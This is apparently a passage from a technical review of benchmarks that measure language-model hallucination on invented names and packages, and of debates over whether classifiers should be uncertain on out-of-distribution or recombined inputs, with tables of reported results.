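The comparison with rare concepts is fairer if the invented names look real. Jung and Gonen had two people rate 50 invented terms, 60 invented entities, 10 rare real terms and 12 rare real entities from 1 to 5. The invented terms scored slightly higher than the real ones for plausibility (3.9 against 3.5), and the invented entities scored lower (3.7 against 4.3). Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few real names this is weak evidence that the invented and real names are equally plausible. The two raters also barely agreed on how plausible the terms were. The invented entities were significantly less specific than the real ones (2.6 against 3.6), so some may look more like vague descriptions than proper names.

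Some of the concepts may exist. Jung and Gonen used a model with web search to check their sample of 2,260, and it flagged 4.6% as real. They also searched Dolma for reworded versions and found at least one for 6.9% of the concepts. Leaving out either group changed no model's rate by more than 1.7 percentage points.

An invented concept can also resemble something real that has a different name. Union troops attacked Fort Wagner in South Carolina twice in July 1863, so a model could sensibly answer a question about the "Battle for Wagner" by describing those attacks. The judge might still count this answer as a hallucination if the model didn't point out the difference in name.

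Sometimes a model answers about a different term without saying so. When asked about "deathinducing excitation", one model described the "death-inducing signaling complex", a real group of proteins. Jung and Gonen looked for cases where the substitute was nearly identical to the original and occurred in Dolma. Counting all of these as abstentions would lower the hallucination rate by only 0.45 percentage points on average. They had no reliable way to count substitutions of less similar terms, which are probably more misleading because users receive accurate information about a term they didn't ask about.

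The AI judge seems accurate enough to detect large differences between models. Four people labelled 120 responses, and the judge agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. Small hallucination rates are less certain. If the judge mistook 2% of abstentions for hallucinations, a model that always abstained would appear to hallucinate 2% of the time, more than Llama's 1.4% on dates.

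Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstaining responses and found that 11 included a false claim about something related. The hallucination rate doesn't include these errors.

Web search often helps, because a search that finds nothing gives the model a reason to abstain. But Jung and Gonen argue that searches for rare terms may still return a few results, that search may work less well in languages other than English, and that hospitals and security agencies may not allow it. Their results apply most directly to models used without search.

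PhantomBench also has no random strings to compare with its invented terms. The raters saw "Ppvyi" as an example of an obvious error, but the models were not tested on anything like it, so the benchmark can't measure how much plausibility alone contributes to hallucination. Models hallucinated slightly more about concepts to which a language model assigned a higher probability, and about those more similar to the real concept they came from. Both correlations were only about 0.2, perhaps because nearly all the concepts are fairly plausible. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a test of code generation, found a stronger contrast. Models there were about seven times more likely to fabricate a correctly spelled fictional software package than to fall for a typo.

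## Plausible inventions and visibly flawed requests compared

The sevenfold gap between invented and misspelled packages suggests that language models respond more to how odd a request looks than to whether the thing it names exists. A clean test would vary only how plausible the name looks. Three studies come close, but in each one the inputs also differ in some other way.

### 270 flawed programming requests

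*Refusing the Impossible* tested 17 models, with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, on programming requests that contain a trap. Many of them name a *package*, ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript), crates.io (for Rust) or PyPI (for Python). Invented names are a security risk because an attacker can register a package under a name that models tend to invent and wait for someone to install it.

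To separate hallucinations from ordinary mistakes, the study asks whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it relies on. A sorting program with a wrong boundary is a mistake. A program that imports a nonexistent package is a hallucination, because the import itself has to go. The taxonomy then classifies each hallucination in three ways:

- **What is false.** Some claims can never be true, such as a program that shrinks every file without losing information. Others are only false at present, such as the existence of a package.
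- **Where the problem would surface.** The code may fail to parse, fail when it looks for something that doesn't exist, or run normally while its comments or explanation make a false claim.
- **What the model does.** It may fabricate confidently, give a warning and then write the code anyway, quietly solve a different task, or produce no usable answer.

The 270 flawed requests fall into 24 kinds, and each comes with a note on what is wrong with it. Another 91 control requests change a flawed request just enough to make it solvable, for instance by naming a real package. Claude Opus 4.6 used the note to label every response as a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer. A response that calls the task impossible but still supplies the code counts as a hallucination. Its labels matched human labels on 94% of 138 responses.

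Overall, the models hallucinated on 54% of the flawed requests, refused 31%, and gave an acceptable answer to the other 15%. The rates varied greatly between kinds:

| Kind of request | Example | Hallucination rate | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent npm package | Add fast routing with "express-fastrouter" | 94% | Point out that it does not exist |
| Nonexistent Rust package | Convert data to JSON with "serde_ultra" | 87% | Point out that it does not exist |
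| Nonexistent C header file | Speed up encryption with "rsa_fastfactor.h" | 76% | Point out that it does not exist |
| Well-known impossibilities (three kinds together) | Count distinct items exactly in a fixed amount of memory | 42% | Explain that it is impossible |
| Misspelled real package | Fetch a web page with a misspelling of "requests" | 14% | Use the real package |
| Modified classic problem | Find the stretch of a list with the largest sum, among stretches of even length | 5% | Solve it |

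The fabrications can be detailed. When asked to use the nonexistent npm package "dotenv-vault-lite", the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models hallucinated on this request.

The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 control requests, so caution does not explain the refusals they did make. Treating refusal as a binary uncertainty score, as with abstention in PhantomBench, gives a pooled AUROC of about 65%. Some hallucinations also contained a warning, and counting these warnings as signs of uncertainty would raise the figure to at most about 71%. Both figures slightly understate the models' ability, because refusal is not the right response to a misspelling.

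### What differs besides plausibility

*Refusing the Impossible* concludes that models refuse requests that look suspicious and comply with those that look ordinary. The kinds of request in the table do differ in how suspicious they look, but they also differ in what a correct response requires.

A misspelled package name closely resembles a real one, and the judge accepts a response that uses the real name. A model can therefore succeed without detecting anything unfamiliar. It may produce the correct spelling only because that spelling is much more common in its training data. An invented package name has no close real match, and silently using a real package in its place counts as a hallucination, even though the judge accepts the same substitution for a misspelled name.

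This scoring difference cannot explain most of the gap. In the study's breakdown, 88% of the responses that quietly solved a different task contained code that would run but made a false claim. Only 18% of the hallucinations about nonexistent packages and features were of that type, so at most about a fifth of those hallucinations can have been substitutions. Accepting all of these as correct would lower the hallucination rate for nonexistent packages and features from about 72% to about 57%, which is still far above 14%. Having a real package with a similar name may still make a misspelling easier to handle.

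The modified classic problem differs from the other cases because nothing in it is missing or impossible. It combines a familiar problem with a familiar restriction to even lengths, and the right response is to write a program. The 5% rate means that models seldom gave an ungrounded answer, such as the textbook solution to the original problem. It doesn't measure whether they can tell that a package doesn't exist.

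Impossible tasks differ from invented packages in what a model could have learned about them. Textbooks explain that exact counting of distinct items needs memory that grows with the number of items, but no text explains that "serde_ultra" does not exist. The results for larger models fit this distinction:

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Nonexistent packages and features | npm and Rust packages only |
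|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models probably know more theorems, which helps them reject impossible tasks. Rejecting an invented package requires recognising that it doesn't exist, and size helps much less with that. The comparison is imperfect because the models in the two smaller groups ran with compressed weights. But two versions of gpt-oss, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, show the same pattern. The larger one hallucinated less on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but no less on nonexistent packages and features (80% against 79%).

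Fabrication rates varied even among correctly spelled invented names. Models fabricated answers for 63% of nonexistent Python and Go modules and 33% of nonexistent Java interfaces, compared with 94% for npm packages. One possible reason is that npm contains many small packages with descriptive names, so almost any such name is believable. However, the samples were small, with 12 requests for npm packages and 10 for Rust packages, and the names chosen for each language may account for part of the difference.

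The hallucination rate also varied with the wording, from 64% for requests presented as internal documentation to 43% or 44% for those presented as a question from a learner or a colleague. Each request appeared in only one wording, so the tasks also differed between these groups.

The choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model explained 15%. This gap is partly due to the design, because the researchers chose kinds of request that ranged from very easy to very hard. In a benchmark of only npm packages, the requests would differ less and probably explain less of the variation. The result is still a reason not to compare hallucination rates from benchmarks with different mixtures of requests.

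A name supplied by the user is also a harder test than an open choice of packages, because the model can fail by accepting an invented name without having to invent one itself. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, in which 16 models chose packages themselves. The average hallucination rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison with 94% is rough. All 17 models in *Refusing the Impossible* have openly available weights, so its rates may not apply to the strongest closed models of 2026.

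### Mixed names and invented names in HalluLens

HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, contains 8,000 *mixed* names, made by swapping words and divided equally among animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. One is "Penapis lusitanica", supposedly an animal. A program checks each mixed name against the database that supplied the words. The benchmark also contains 1,950 *generated* names, which language models invented, such as Storyhouse, supposedly a bookstore in Hong Kong. Two language models propose these names, a third combines them, and a web search removes any that exist.

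The paper's discussion is unreliable about which set is harder. It describes acceptance as generally higher for generated names, and one sentence defines the acceptance rate as the share of cases in which the model does *not* believe that the thing exists. The results table points the other way. Its caption marks lower figures as better, and the paper praises Llama 3.1 405B for its 2.28%. Read in this way, the table confirms that every model accepted mixed names more often:

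| Model | Mixed names accepted | Generated names accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.78% | 6.58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.73% | 7.32% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.48% | 2.28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.86% | 14.77% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.74% | 77.98% |
| Mistral Nemo | 90.87% | 76.12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.70% | 21.47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60.97% | 20.94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.46% | 34.24% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48.12% | 11.16% |
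| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.08% | 10.43% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.49% | 13.40% |
| GPT-4o | 65.89% | 18.74% |

The average acceptance rate is 57.9% for mixed names and 24.3% for generated ones. The mixed-name figures for the two Gemma models are too favourable because these models decline questions about medicines whether or not the medicine exists. If they declined every medicine question, they accepted about 78% and 81% of the species names.

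The two sets rank the models similarly. The reported rank correlation of 0.59 means that they put 62 of the 78 possible pairs of models in the same order. But Claude 3 Haiku had the third-highest acceptance rate on mixed names and the fourth-lowest on generated ones, so a tester who used only one kind of invention could misjudge a model.

The difference in subjects may matter as much as the method, because species names give a model more clues than the name of a shop does. "Lusitanica" means "Portuguese", so a model can guess where the animal lives. One Claude model described the invented "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant of the genus Koponeniella, native to Mexico, and added that it could not confidently provide anything more. The scoring counts such an answer as acceptance, even though the model expressed some doubt.

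The lower rates for generated names can't be due only to models recognising their own inventions, because Mistral Nemo helped to invent the names and still accepted 76% of them. To find out how much the construction method matters, a tester would have to use both methods for the same subject, for example by also asking a language model to invent species names.

### Names built from letter pairs

Mixed names keep whole words. A method closer to random replacement keeps only the statistics of the letters. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used names made in this way to study how firmly models hold factual beliefs. The method counts how often each letter follows another in a list of real names and then writes a new name one letter at a time. The probability of a name with letters c₁ to c_n is

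$$P(c_1\dots c_n)=P(c_1\mid \text{start})\;\prod_{i=2}^{n}P(c_i\mid c_{i-1})\;P(\text{end}\mid c_n).$$

In a list of three cities, Paris, Surat and Turin, a third of the names start with T, which is always followed by u, and u by r. After r comes i twice and a once, and after a comes r once and t once. "Turat" therefore has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/18. It isn't on the list, but every pair of neighbouring letters in it appears in a name that is. "Surin" has a probability of 1/9, but it is a real city in Thailand, so the results need checking. The researchers compared invented places with a geographical database, drugs and diseases with medical databases, and ordinary words with English word lists. They also searched the web for the places and the medical names.

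The finished test statements combine two such names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" or "Alumil is indicated for the treatment of reticers." The names recombine familiar pairs of letters into unfamiliar words that still look like names. Drawing each letter independently would be pure random replacement and would mostly produce unpronounceable strings.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to sort statements into true, false and neither, with the invented statements as examples of "neither". They then added other statements that the model does not reject as premises, and measured the *stability* of each belief as the share of these that did not push it below a threshold. Typical stability across 12 models was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings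 of words. They did not test whether models decline questions about the invented names.

The premises included invented statements as well as real ones, so these scores don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar names. An earlier study, by Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, comes closer to doing so. It placed 100 statements in front of a question about a real fact, such as whether Surat is in India, and offered the answers true, false and neither. The 100 statements concerned either invented names or well-known fictional ones, such as Bikini Bottom. The researchers counted how often a model stopped calling a fact true that it had called true without the added statements. These are the median rates for 21 models:

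| Statements placed before the question | City locations | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Letter-pair names modelled on real names | 51% | 49% |
| Letter-pair names modelled on fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional names, in correct and incorrect statements | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional names, in correct statements only | 17% | 29% |

The difference between invented and fictional names was smaller for medicines. The kinds of statement ranked in mostly the same order with 20 or 50 added statements.

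This design controls for appearance better than the programming requests do. The invented names are modelled on fictional ones and have similar letter pairs, so the main intended difference is whether the names appeared in the model's training data. The models also assigned the invented names the lowest probabilities of any group. But the statements also differ because a fictional city may be located in a real place, as Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, while the invented statements contain no real places.

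The invented names in the experiment also made the models doubt facts they had previously accepted. This response is unusual, and a user would not want it from an uncertainty estimate. After a hundred unrecognisable statements, the models may have treated the text as fiction or nonsense and answered the final question on that basis.

The best evidence on how models respond to the names themselves comes from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), whose paper *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* introduced the letter-statistics datasets. They asked 16 models directly whether each statement was true, false or neither. The models tended to overuse one answer, and for one version of Qwen 2.5 this was "false". That is a poor answer to a statement about invented places, because the datasets also contain negated statements, such as that an invented city is *not* in an invented country, and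 a model that calls both a statement and its negation false contradicts itself.

Probes trained on all three categories did much better than asking the models directly. The models' activations therefore contained information about the invented statements that their answers did not reflect, as Srinivas and colleagues found with invented people. Here too, the probes learned from labelled examples and may have relied partly on unusual spelling, since matching the letter pairs does not remove every trace of how a name was made.

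### The missing comparison with gibberish

No study appears to have tested pure gibberish and plausible inventions with the same prompts. Jung and Gonen showed examples of both, but only to their human raters.

Such a test could separate two explanations for the low hallucination rate on misspelled packages. The tester would request the same programming task with each of three invented package names: a plausible name, a name built from letter pairs, and a random string. None of them should closely resemble a real package. If models rejected the random string and accepted the plausible name, the name's appearance alone would affect their response. If they accepted both, their success on misspelled packages would more likely come from the misspelled names' similarity to real ones. A name such as "Purvity", which the raters saw as an example of a well-formed term, would be unsuitable because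 it is only one letter away from "purity".

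## Should a new combination make a model uncertain?

A coding model should not accept an invented package, but a classifier may be able to classify a new combination of familiar features correctly. Low uncertainty on such a combination could mean that the classifier failed to detect that the input was new, or that it had learned enough to handle it. Researchers disagree about whether a test should reward uncertainty on OOD inputs.

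### Uncertainty as a sign of ignorance

The usual view is that a good epistemic score should be higher on OOD inputs. In their paper on the *probly* software library, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) describe an input from a distribution the model has never seen as the "prototypical case of ignorance".

Their benchmark uses the standard protocol. They fine-tune a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compute epistemic uncertainty for equal numbers of ordinary and OOD images, and report the AUROC averaged over three runs. The near-OOD images come from SSB-hard, whose classes are easy to confuse with ImageNet's, and from NINCO, whose creators checked every image for objects from the training classes. The far-OOD images come from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and from Textures.

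Hofman and colleagues also measure *selective prediction*, in which the model may decline the ordinary test images it is least sure about. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share declined. These are some of their results:

| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 77.7% | 77.9% | 92.7% |
| Ensemble | 78.3% | 82.0% | 93.5% |
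| CreRL (a set of plausible probability distributions) | 80.6% | 82.7% | 92.7% |
| Laplace (a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights) | 78.5% | 82.1% | 91.6% |
| Bayes-by-Backprop | 74.8% | 77.8% | 93.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 78.8% | 80.3% | 91.4% |

The ensemble, CreRL and Laplace beat the single network by four to five points on far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, temperature scaling slightly beat the ensemble, even though Hofman and colleagues note that calibration methods like it can only capture aleatoric uncertainty. A higher AUROC is therefore weak evidence of a better epistemic estimate. Laplace was better than the single network at detection but worse at selective prediction, and Bayes-by-Backprop showed the opposite pattern. This difference may come partly from the benchmark's use of total uncertainty for selective prediction and epistemic uncertainty for detection.

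The averages also combine datasets with different results. The ensemble's AUROC was 71.7% on SSB-hard, 84.9% on NINCO, 82.5% on Textures and 81.5% on iNaturalist, so NINCO, a near-OOD set, was easier to detect than both far-OOD sets. Results also depend on the formula for epistemic uncertainty. For SNGP, replacing the entropy-based formula with one that counts only disagreement about the top class lowered the AUROC on iNaturalist from 78.1% to 50.6%.

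If epistemic uncertainty measures what a model could still learn, it should also help choose which examples to label next. On one table in the benchmark, an ensemble's accuracy averaged 78.3% over successive rounds of labelling when examples were chosen by epistemic uncertainty and 85.7% when they were chosen by total uncertainty. A single network trained on randomly chosen examples averaged 87.5%. Hofman and colleagues suggest that the estimates may be at fault rather than the principle.

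### What a classifier has no reason to learn

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that better estimates would not be enough. They first argue that training rewards a classifier only for features that separate its classes. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Because training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, the dogs' embeddings overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

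Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate embeddings of ImageNet photographs from embeddings of out-of-distribution photographs, using labelled examples of both. They treat its error as a minimum for any detector that uses those embeddings. For the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, this error was still over 5% on images from classes outside ImageNet's thousand.

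This minimum is less strict than they suggest, because a linear classifier can't use differences in spread, such as when one group of patients' measurements vary less than usual. Earlier layers may also retain information that the last layer has lost. But neither objection explains why the classifier would learn to tell cats from dogs.

Li and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about the label from unfamiliarity of the input. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier should be unsure which label applies, even though the photographs are in-distribution. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, networks were often confident about pictures of striped textures, and the scores could not separate these pictures from ordinary images.

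A threshold on the maximum class probability that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images (the FPR95), averaged across 14 networks and three OOD datasets. A random score would have accepted 95% of the OOD images, so the maximum class probability does help somewhat to distinguish unfamiliar images from ordinary ones.

Their example from language is less convincing. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on SNLI, a dataset of sentences about image captions. The uncertainty scores accepted 95 to 96% of the SNLI examples, which Li and colleagues count as a failure. But SNLI has the same task and the same three answers, so BART's confidence was justified if it answered most of the examples correctly. The paper doesn't show whether it did, because it gives BART's accuracy only on the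 original dataset.

### Red squares and blue circles

Recombinations raise the same problem, because the model may be able to work out the correct answer for a new combination. Valentin considers two features, each with value A or B, where training includes every combination except (B, B). He asks whether (B, B) should count as OOD even if the model performs well on it. He wants a certified model to handle new combinations of familiar features correctly.

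Whether that is reasonable depends on what the training data rule out. Suppose a classifier has seen only red squares, labelled "yes", and blue circles, labelled "no". At least four rules fit these data perfectly:

| Rule for "yes" | Red square | Blue circle | Red circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a square | yes | no | no | yes |
| It is red | yes | no | yes | no |
| It is both | yes | no | no | no |
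| It is either | yes | no | yes | yes |

If the designer knows that shape decides the label, only the first rule is left, and a confident prediction for a blue square is justified. The designer could build this knowledge in by converting the images to greyscale. Without this knowledge, a confident prediction isn't justified, because colour explains the labels as well as shape does.

Adding red circles labelled "no" gives three of the four combinations, as in Valentin's example. This eliminates two rules, but the remaining two still give different labels to the blue square, so the classifier also needs a preference for simple rules. If each one-feature rule starts with a probability of 0.4 and each two-feature rule with 0.1, adding the red circles raises the probability of "yes" for a blue square from 0.5 to 0.8.

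The example also helps test Li and colleagues' third argument, which concerns epistemic uncertainty. Most methods represent it as uncertainty about the model's weights. With enough in-distribution data this uncertainty disappears, yet OOD inputs still exist, so Li and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty cannot measure whether an input is OOD. In their experiment, a classifier with uncertain weights in its last layer became worse at detecting OOD inputs as its training set grew, and its performance approached that of a classifier with fixed weights.

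More data remove the doubt only if they determine every weight. Let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The logit for "yes" is

$$z = w_s s + w_c c.$$

In the red squares and blue circles, s always equals c, so the data provide information only about the sum of the two weights. The logit for a blue square is their difference, w_s − w_c. If the weights start out independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, this difference still has mean 0 and variance 2 after a million training images. The classifier can become certain about red squares while its epistemic uncertainty about blue squares stays as high as before training.

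Now suppose that one training image in a hundred breaks the link between colour and shape. With enough data, the classifier will learn which feature matters and become less uncertain about blue squares. If the effects of colour and shape simply add up, this is desirable, because the classifier has learned how to label blue squares. Training on more squares and circles can't teach it to label a yellow triangle correctly, but may still make it confident about one. Li and colleagues' argument is therefore much stronger for unseen classes than for recombinations.

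As with the correlated features, an ensemble misses this uncertainty if all its members learn to use the same feature. A tester who trains only one network might mistake luck for generalisation. Suppose that three in five networks trained only on red squares and blue circles learn to use shape, and the rest learn to use colour. If shape is the correct feature, a single network has a 60% chance of labelling the blue square correctly.

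### Scoring the answer as well as the uncertainty

Valentin's test of held-out combinations measures whether the model still performs well. By default it repeats this for 20 random choices of combination, and the model passes if its performance is always more than 90% of its performance on an ordinary split. A standard OOD test of the same images would instead give the model a higher score for being less certain about them. This kind of test gives the intensive care models a lower score for failing to flag the planned admissions as OOD, although their predictions for those patients were as good as usual.

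The two approaches can rank models in opposite orders. Imagine three classifiers tested on 100 ordinary images and 100 recombinations. All three are right about 95% of the ordinary images and give each of them a confidence of 95%. On the recombinations, each classifier has a single confidence level:

| Classifier | Accuracy on recombinations | Confidence on recombinations | Detection AUROC | Accuracy on all 200 images | Accuracy on the most confident half |
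|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalises | 95% | 95% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Fails, with low confidence | 55% | 55% | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| Fails, with high confidence | 55% | 95% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

The classifier that fails on nearly half the recombinations gets a perfect detection score. The classifier that generalises and the one that is confidently wrong get the same detection score as each other, although the gap between confidence and accuracy on recombinations is zero for the first and 40 points for the second. Calibration measures that gap, but the classifier that generalises and the one with the perfect detection score are equally well calibrated, so the tester also needs to record accuracy.

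The accuracy of the most confident half, a form of selective accuracy, shows whether declining uncertain cases would prevent errors. It depends on the mix of inputs. If only one image in a hundred were a recombination, the three classifiers would have almost the same accuracy overall, so testers should also report results for recombinations separately. Hofman and colleagues' benchmark can't provide this comparison, because it tests selective prediction only on ordinary images and its OOD images belong to unseen classes.

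### Tuning on one kind of outlier

Even when detection is the right goal, a tester can overestimate a detector by tuning and testing it on the same kind of outlier. *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) proposed a procedure, OD-test, to prevent this. It uses one dataset of ordinary images, a second of outliers for choosing the detector's threshold and other settings, and a third of different outliers for measuring its accuracy. It repeats this for every compatible combination of datasets.

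A network trained directly to separate ordinary images from one set of outliers was almost perfect on new images from those two sources. On outliers from a third source, its accuracy averaged 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the methods compared averaged less than 80%. Measuring the distance to the nearest training image did better on average than a threshold on the maximum class probability.

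A detector tuned on random replacement can likewise fail on recombination. Suppose a detector for the two correlated features flags any row containing a value beyond some limit. If the tester tunes it on rows where 10 has replaced one value, a limit of 5 works almost perfectly. With that limit, it flags no rows like (2, −2), so its accuracy on a balanced test of these and ordinary rows is 50%.

Li and colleagues give an example in which perfect knowledge of the training distribution doesn't produce the best detector, and the best detector for one kind of outlier does worse than chance on another. The in-distribution values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the OOD values from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging values with a low probability under the true training distribution gives an AUROC of about 86%. Flagging large positive values gives 92%, the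 best possible. But if the OOD values had a mean of −2 instead, flagging large positive values would give only 8%, while flagging low-probability values would still give 86%.

Adding an "other" class has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other" but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

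### The case for keeping detection

Detection is still useful in some cases despite these objections. A score can be informative even if it measures something slightly different from what was intended, as the results for ensembles on far-OOD images suggest. Detection also makes sense when an input has no correct label, or when a recording error produces an extreme value and a ReLU network's confidence rises regardless of the evidence.

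In *What classifiers know what they don't?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) argue that a classifier should use uncertainty estimates to abstain when it meets an unknown class. They chose 266 familiar and 266 unfamiliar classes from ImageNet, so that a classifier couldn't detect the unfamiliar ones from differences between image collections. Their benchmark also measures accuracy and calibration on the familiar classes. Ensembles were among the best methods at recognising both familiar and unfamiliar classes. But Belghazi and Lopez-Paz exclude problems in which every test image has a correct label among the training classes, so their case for abstention doesn't extend to a new combination of familiar features, such as a blue square, whose correct label is a training class.

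Li and colleagues report that one remedy, Outlier Exposure, improved detection on most of their datasets of unseen classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes with a changed appearance, such as blurred or noisy pictures. This drop matters for recombinations because training a model to be unsure about anything unusual may prevent it from handling new combinations that it otherwise could.

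Pretraining on many classes helped too, but some of the largest gains came from networks whose pretraining data had included the supposedly unseen classes. It is debatable whether images of those classes were still OOD.

### What counts as unfamiliar to a language model

This problem is worse for language models, whose training data cover much of the web. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs as blurry for such models, and *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that true OOD datasets are hard to define for them. The second paper therefore starts with a small model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no typos, so misspelling a chosen share of the words, with one typo in each, produces inputs that are almost certainly new. The model reads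 one character at a time, so a misspelling doesn't also change how the text divides into tokens. This method gives good control over what is unfamiliar, but only for a toy model.

For a large language model it may be more practical to ask what would make the answer better. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate out *specification uncertainty*, the part that the user could remove by clarifying the request. They deleted key information from passages, had another model generate five possible clarifications of each one, and measured how much the answers depended on the clarification. The table shows AUROCs for an ensemble of Gemma models:

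| Part of the uncertainty | Detecting missing information | Detecting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 77.1% | 66.0% |
| Aleatoric, after clarification | 57.6% | 75.4% |
| Epistemic | 53.0% | 61.5% |

Epistemic uncertainty was the least useful part for both purposes. Specification uncertainty did only slightly better than ordinary total uncertainty on these passages (77.1% against 76.1%), but much better on ambiguous questions without a passage (66.8% against 48.7%).

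If a user gave a language model one red square and one blue circle as examples of how to sort objects, the model could be uncertain where to put a blue square. This uncertainty would come from the request, and the model could remove it by asking whether shape or colour matters. A test that accepts only an answer or a refusal could not give credit for that question.
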